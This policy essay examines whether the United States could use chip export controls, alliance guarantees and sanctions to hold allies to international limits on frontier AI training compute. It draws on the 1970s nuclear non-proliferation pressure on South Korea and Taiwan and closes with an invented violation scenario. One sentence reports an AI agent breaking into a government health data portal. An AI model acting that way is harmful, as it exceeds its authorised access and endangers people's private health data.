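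Few allies could get near a limit set at today's frontier. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta as the leading developers, all American companies. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) estimated that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, the next closest actor would probably need a couple of years. France, where Mistral is based, is one candidate. The estimate is a year old and may be out of date, because the field moves quickly.

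Many more allies could reach a lower limit. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, or arithmetic operations, for a single training run. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B had each used four or five times that much by 2025.

### What the proposals would take away

O'Keefe modelled his plan on Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace". Its members would regulate frontier AI at home, share the benefits of safe systems with poorer states, and keep advanced chips and large amounts of cloud computing from outsiders. Alliances matter in this plan because allies make the chips and the machines. He estimated that the United States and its democratic allies contributed more than 90 per cent of the value of the chip supply chain. A member that broke the rules would risk expulsion and lose access to frontier hardware and software, but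 the penalty would not include losing military protection.

Access to chips is also the main incentive in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). An international agency would certify each state's regulation of frontier AI, and a state without a certificate could not import advanced chips. The paper also suggests that the United States and its allies could carry out the largest training runs in a joint public-private project.

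Scher and colleagues go further, proposing an agreement that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those above 10²². It would also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and the drafters expect the two to attract nearly every other state. They suggest encouraging reluctant governments with benefits "such as security and access to AI infrastructure". That is the closest any of these proposals comes to a security guarantee, but in the main text they don't explain who would protect whom, or threaten to end the protection. The penalties they list are diplomatic pressure, visa bans and economic sanctions, followed if necessary by other means of disrupting the project.

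*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a state making an aggressive bid for dominance in AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by cyberattack or possibly by striking its data centres. The paper calls this deterrent Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The threat works better between adversaries than between allies, since a patron that attacked its ally's data centre would badly damage the alliance. But it suggests a narrower way to coerce an ally than leaving the alliance. A patron could announce that its guarantee would not cover a data centre that broke the limit, so the ally would have to defend that site against China without help. The obvious danger is that China would attack the site and the war would spread.

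None of these plans makes a defence commitment conditional on an AI limit. This fits the Cold War record fairly well, since Washington got its clearest results in Seoul and Taipei by threatening to withhold reactors, fuel and credit. Whether the same method would work for AI depends on how far the conditions behind those results would apply again.

### Chips and reactor fuel

An ally that wants to train a frontier system depends on the United States at least as heavily as South Korea did in 1975. South Korea could also talk to Canada and France about reactors. The ally needs thousands of specialised chips, and O'Keefe describes those of the American company Nvidia as the gold standard. The largest providers of rented computing power are American too.

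But a reactor needs new fuel regularly, whereas a chip keeps working after delivery. The American threat to withhold fuel from Kori-1 would have hurt South Korea even after the reactor was finished. A government cut off from new chips keeps the ones it has. They will be out of date in a few years, but a training run may take only weeks. Withholding chips is therefore a good way to stop an ally from building a large data centre, but it would do little to stop the ally from using one it already has. Scher and colleagues accept this when they insist on finding existing chips as well as tracking new ones.

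Engineers might be able to make chips more like fuel, so that a supplier could cut off their use after export. O'Keefe mentions hardware mechanisms that would prevent an exported chip from doing some kinds of risky work, and Scher and colleagues want tamper-resistant ones. If a chip needed a new licence every month, the supplier could stop a training run halfway through by withholding the licence. O'Keefe calls the idea speculative, and nobody yet knows how well such mechanisms would resist a well-funded government trying to defeat them.

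The suppliers would also have to act together. In the 1970s the Americans needed help from Canada and West Germany, both of which had their own exports to think about. The AI supply chain is more concentrated. In 2024, according to O'Keefe, the Taiwanese company TSMC made 90 per cent of advanced AI chips, and only the Dutch company ASML could build the most advanced machines for printing them. If the American, Taiwanese and Dutch governments agreed to cut off a violator, it would have almost no other suppliers.

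Technology denial is difficult because the violator might be one of the suppliers. South Korea was only a customer in 1975, but it is now home to Samsung, one of TSMC's two main competitors. If the Netherlands or Taiwan broke an AI limit, the United States would be threatening a company that its own chip supply depends on. Technology denial would probably work best against an ally like Poland, which buys chips and makes few of the things needed to produce them.

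China could also supply a violator with chips. Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind, but he also said China had ordered few of the Nvidia chips it was allowed to buy because it was building its own industry. Beijing would have commercial and political reasons to sell to America's allies if it stayed outside the limit, but would want them cut off if it joined. Coe and Vaynman's account of the Cold War, in which each superpower restrained its allies partly so that the other would do the same, seems the better guide here. An AI limit without China would leave Chinese chipmakers free to supply violators, and the United States would be unlikely to accept it anyway.

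### How long the patron would have

Suppose that each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100, and that the developer achieves 40 per cent of that in practice. Each chip then does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 10,000 chips takes

10²⁶ ÷ (10⁴ × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 289 days.

With ten times as many chips, it takes about 29 days. The table gives the times for other clusters and for the lower ceiling that Scher and colleagues propose.

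| Chips | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 495 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 289 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |

The first row is included because Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. The limit is that small because a cluster of 1,000 could pass their ceiling on training compute in a month. Sixteen chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so 1,000 would have cost about $31 million. Newer, faster chips would shorten all the times in the table.

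American diplomats in Seoul had much longer to persuade Park. The embassy first reported its suspicions in July 1974, and Park shelved the French plant at the end of December 1975. Between those dates, a cluster of 100,000 chips could have completed eighteen runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, one after another. Four of those runs would have fitted between Sneider's request to the minister of science in August 1975 and Park's concession. Park also had no plant when he gave way. American intelligence thought he could not have a bomb before 1980, so if the first attempt to persuade him had failed, the Americans would still have had several years to try again.

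The patron gets some of this time back while the ally builds the cluster. If an ally needs eighteen months to order the chips, find the electricity and put up the building, a patron that notices the first order has about nineteen months before a cluster of 100,000 chips finishes its run. That is slightly longer than the roughly seventeen months Washington spent on Park. With 10,000 chips, the patron has more than two years. The eighteen months is an assumption, and the time could be shorter where the building already exists.

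So almost everything depends on whether the patron objects to the data centre or waits for the training run. A large data centre is easier to find than a laboratory where one scientist is enriching uranium with lasers, because it needs a great deal of electricity and chips that very few factories make. Shared intelligence and regular visits between allies make it easier still. But building a data centre doesn't break a limit on training, and its owner may truthfully say that it will run existing models for hospitals and banks. The patron is then in the same position as the Americans in 1975, who objected to a plant because of what it could do later, even though their ally could legally own it.

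International inspectors could help by checking how the chips are used. Scher and colleagues would give them continuous physical access, at least at first, because current methods cannot reliably confirm from a distance what a chip is doing. In 1975 the United States rejected inspection as a substitute for cancelling the plant, since South Korea could expel the inspectors and keep the plutonium. This objection is stronger for a cluster that needs 29 days, and would be a reason to keep clusters smaller as well as inspect them.

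The limit would also have to become stricter as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After two years, a system that once took 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵, and the cluster of 10,000 chips could train it in 32 days. A patron would have to keep returning to its ally with stricter demands or stop the methods from improving. The draft agreement would do the latter by restricting research, which by its estimate only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do. Interviewing all of them would be much more demanding for an ally than counting fuel rods was.

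### The price of restraint

South Korea and Taiwan could get electricity from reactors without owning a reprocessing plant, so giving up the plants meant little commercial loss. Frontier AI, by contrast, may be worth a great deal of money. The earlier model, again with invented numbers, can show how this difference affects a threat to leave.

Suppose full protection is still worth 100 and the ally still sees a 0.6 chance that its patron would defend it. An AI system probably replaces less of that protection than a bomb would, so this example lowers the share from 0.5 to 0.1. Breaking the limit then adds only 4 to the ally's security, and the ally would then lose 54 if the patron left. The ally also expects a profit from the system after paying for it. If that profit is 20, the ally gains 24 in all, and it stops only if it sees at least a 44 per cent chance that the patron will leave, compared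 with one in three for the bomb. If the profit is 50, the ally would be no worse off than before even if the patron were certain to leave.

An ally is unlikely to believe there is a 44 per cent chance that the United States would abandon it over a training run. American officials could not persuade people that the chance was that high even over troop payments, where they had a much more direct interest. The threat of abandonment might become more believable if governments came to think that frontier AI decides wars, but the ally's AI system would then also replace more of the American protection, so the ally would have less to fear from losing it.

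The patron could reduce the ally's gain from breaking the limit by offering a substitute. CNAS (2025) recommends that the US government give other countries access to useful AI applications so that they want less frontier computing of their own, though its aim is to keep America's lead, not to uphold a limit. O'Keefe's list of benefits includes subsidised use of frontier models, help in adapting them to local needs, and cash. In the example, a substitute worth 15 of the 20 would bring the ally's total gain down to 9, and a one in six chance of losing its patron would be enough to deter it. Sneider made a similar offer in December 1975, when he promised help with reactors, fuel and training in place of the French plant.

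An ally might well accept a limit in exchange for shared chips and models. Most countries have no frontier developer and already use American systems, so they would be giving up an ambition rather than an existing industry. But the exchange would deepen the dependence that made them want their own system. If a country's hospitals and tax offices ran on an American model, Washington would have a new service it could cut off. O'Keefe has the opposite worry, that a state might take the shared chips and models and then leave the agreement. The patron could guard against this by keeping the models on its own servers, but that would make the ally more dependent.

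A common limit would also make restraint easier, because an ally that complied wouldn't fall behind competitors held to the same limit. Under the non-proliferation regime, by contrast, South Korea was asked to give up a plant while Japan kept a larger one. But this advantage lasts only as long as the limit also applies to the patron.

### Who holds the patron to it?

In 1975 the United States already had nuclear weapons, and the NPT allowed it to keep them. An AI development limit would have to bind the United States itself, which is the country closest to breaking it because American companies lead the field. No ally has troops defending the United States that it could threaten to withdraw.

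American policy in 2026 made the problem worse. In September President Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Görgen (2026) complains in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that the accord leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose sanctions. Trump later said in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. Bessent argues that American laboratories need to keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A government that holds these views would have no use for leverage to enforce a limit.

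America's allies have reason to want an AI limit. Australia has said that an AI agent (a system that acts by itself) built with OpenAI's models broke into a government health data portal. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) contrasts Burnham's warning with Trump's view that AI needs no guardrail except a strong and smart president. It adds that the American government's AI safety centre gets about $10 million a year, an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Britain's dependence on the United States might let Washington hold it to a limit, but could also let Washington discourage it from asking for one. The Pax Silica declaration already commits American partners to favour growth over strict regulation.

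Allies have some leverage over the United States. They can't withdraw a security guarantee, but the Netherlands could refuse to sell or service its chipmaking machines, and Taiwan could in theory withhold chips. Taiwan is very unlikely to do so, because it needs American arms more than American companies need any single shipment. The Dutch have more room to refuse, since they face no immediate threat of invasion and have other allies in Europe. But if they tried to slow American AI, they would risk Washington bringing its NATO commitments into the dispute.

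China is the only country that could hold the United States to a limit by threatening to resume its own development. The draft by Scher and colleagues reflects this by giving each of the two countries its own means of checking the other and making them the first members of the governing council. The plan answers the objection about compliance by treating states unequally, since allies would obey a limit that the United States and China could change. European allies accepted a similar arrangement over nuclear weapons, though West Germany demanded concessions before signing. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes an alternative, a joint project that would give allies a share in the largest systems, much as the Multilateral Force would have given them a share in a nuclear fleet, but it would raise the same question of who decides.

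American policy could change. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published legislative proposals in November, including measures to manage the pace of frontier development. If the United States passed such a law, it could ask its allies to match it. Without one, allies would see an American demand for restraint as an attempt to protect American companies from competition, and in many cases they would be right.

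### One guarantee and many demands

The United States already uses its protection of allies as leverage in disputes over military spending, trade, Chinese equipment and nuclear weapons. Each new demand attached to the guarantee makes the others harder to enforce. An ally that expects to lose American protection in a dispute over AI has less reason to make trade concessions to keep it. And if the United States withdraws its protection over one issue, it can no longer threaten to do so over the others.

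The most serious risk is that a patron trying to stop a training run could give a satisfied ally with no nuclear ambitions a strong motive to build a bomb. In the earlier example, a bomb costs 10 and supplies half of full protection. An ally whose belief in its patron is 0.9 would lose 5 by building one, so it doesn't. If a threat over AI lowers that belief to 0.7, the ally would gain 5 by building the bomb. If the patron carries out the threat and withdraws its guarantee, the gain rises to 40.

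This would worry an American president most in South Korea, where a bomb already has wide public support, and hardly at all in Portugal. But South Koreans would probably notice if the United States threatened Portugal over AI. Lanoszka's point about what a patron loses by ending an alliance applies here too, because the other allies would have to consider which of their own policies might draw the next threat.

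Allies accept a lot from a protector they cannot replace, as West Germany did over the NPT. If Washington and Beijing agreed on an AI limit and cared about it as much as the superpowers cared about the NPT, most allies would probably sign for the same reason, even if nobody threatened to withdraw troops. Dependence might be enough to get governments into an agreement, but it is much less certain that it would make one of them switch off a data centre within a month.

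### An illustrative violation

In this invented case, a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP is in force, and the United States and China both observe it. A company in an allied country has 100,000 chips in a registered data centre and tells inspectors that it is running existing models. In fact, it has begun a training run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Under the earlier assumptions, the run will pass the limit on day 29 and finish on day 87. On day 10, an employee tells the inspectors about the run.

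| Day | The patron's step | Lever | What the ally gets by stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Asks the government privately to pause the run and admit inspectors; repeats that the guarantee stands | Reassurance | No publicity, and no penalty if the government did not know |
| 14 | Holds back chips, spare parts and software updates, together with the other suppliers | Technology denial | Deliveries resume when inspectors confirm the pause |
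| 21 | Suspends access to American models and computing services | Technology denial | Access returns, with extra computing for permitted uses |
| 29 | Demands that the government seal the partly trained model; prepares trade sanctions | Technology denial and economic sanctions | The sanctions never start |
| 45 | Suspends military and intelligence cooperation that relies on AI | Limited alliance coercion | Cooperation returns in stages |

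The patron has little choice but to move quickly, given the training times in the table. Two weeks of silence, a normal pause in Sneider's negotiations, would use up most of the time before the limit. Governments would therefore have to agree on the first two steps in advance, and suppliers would need the legal power to stop deliveries before anyone had proved a violation. Some accusations would be wrong. A patron that cut off an innocent ally's chips for a week would owe it compensation, and the agreement should settle that in advance too.

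The first request goes to the government because only the government can send someone to turn off the power. It may be willing, because a company that has deceived inspectors has probably deceived its own government too, and ministers have a good reason to stop it before their country gets the blame. Most such violations might end on day 12. The later steps are for a government that knew about the run or ordered it. O'Keefe admits that states would find it harder to regulate their own AI projects than those of private companies.

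The suspension of military cooperation on day 45 follows the model of Grenell's letter to Berlin, in that the patron can present the penalty as a precaution. The penalty is closely related to the offence, and the ally can see how to reverse it. None of the penalties in the table involves American troops or the defence treaty. If the patron threatened to withdraw either, the ally would conclude that its safety depended on a dispute about computing, and if the ally did not believe the threat, the patron would have to back down or leave.

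If the run finishes on day 87, the patron has to contain a finished model instead of stopping its training. Inspectors can weigh and remove the few kilograms of metal that a reprocessing plant produces, but a trained model is a file that the company could have copied before they arrived. The United States was able to take back Taiwan's heavy water and watch the Taiwanese fill a plant with concrete, but no inspector could certify that an ally had deleted the last copy of a model. The patron could still limit the violator's supply of the chips needed to run the model widely, but it would have to decide how long to do this to a country it was still promising to defend.
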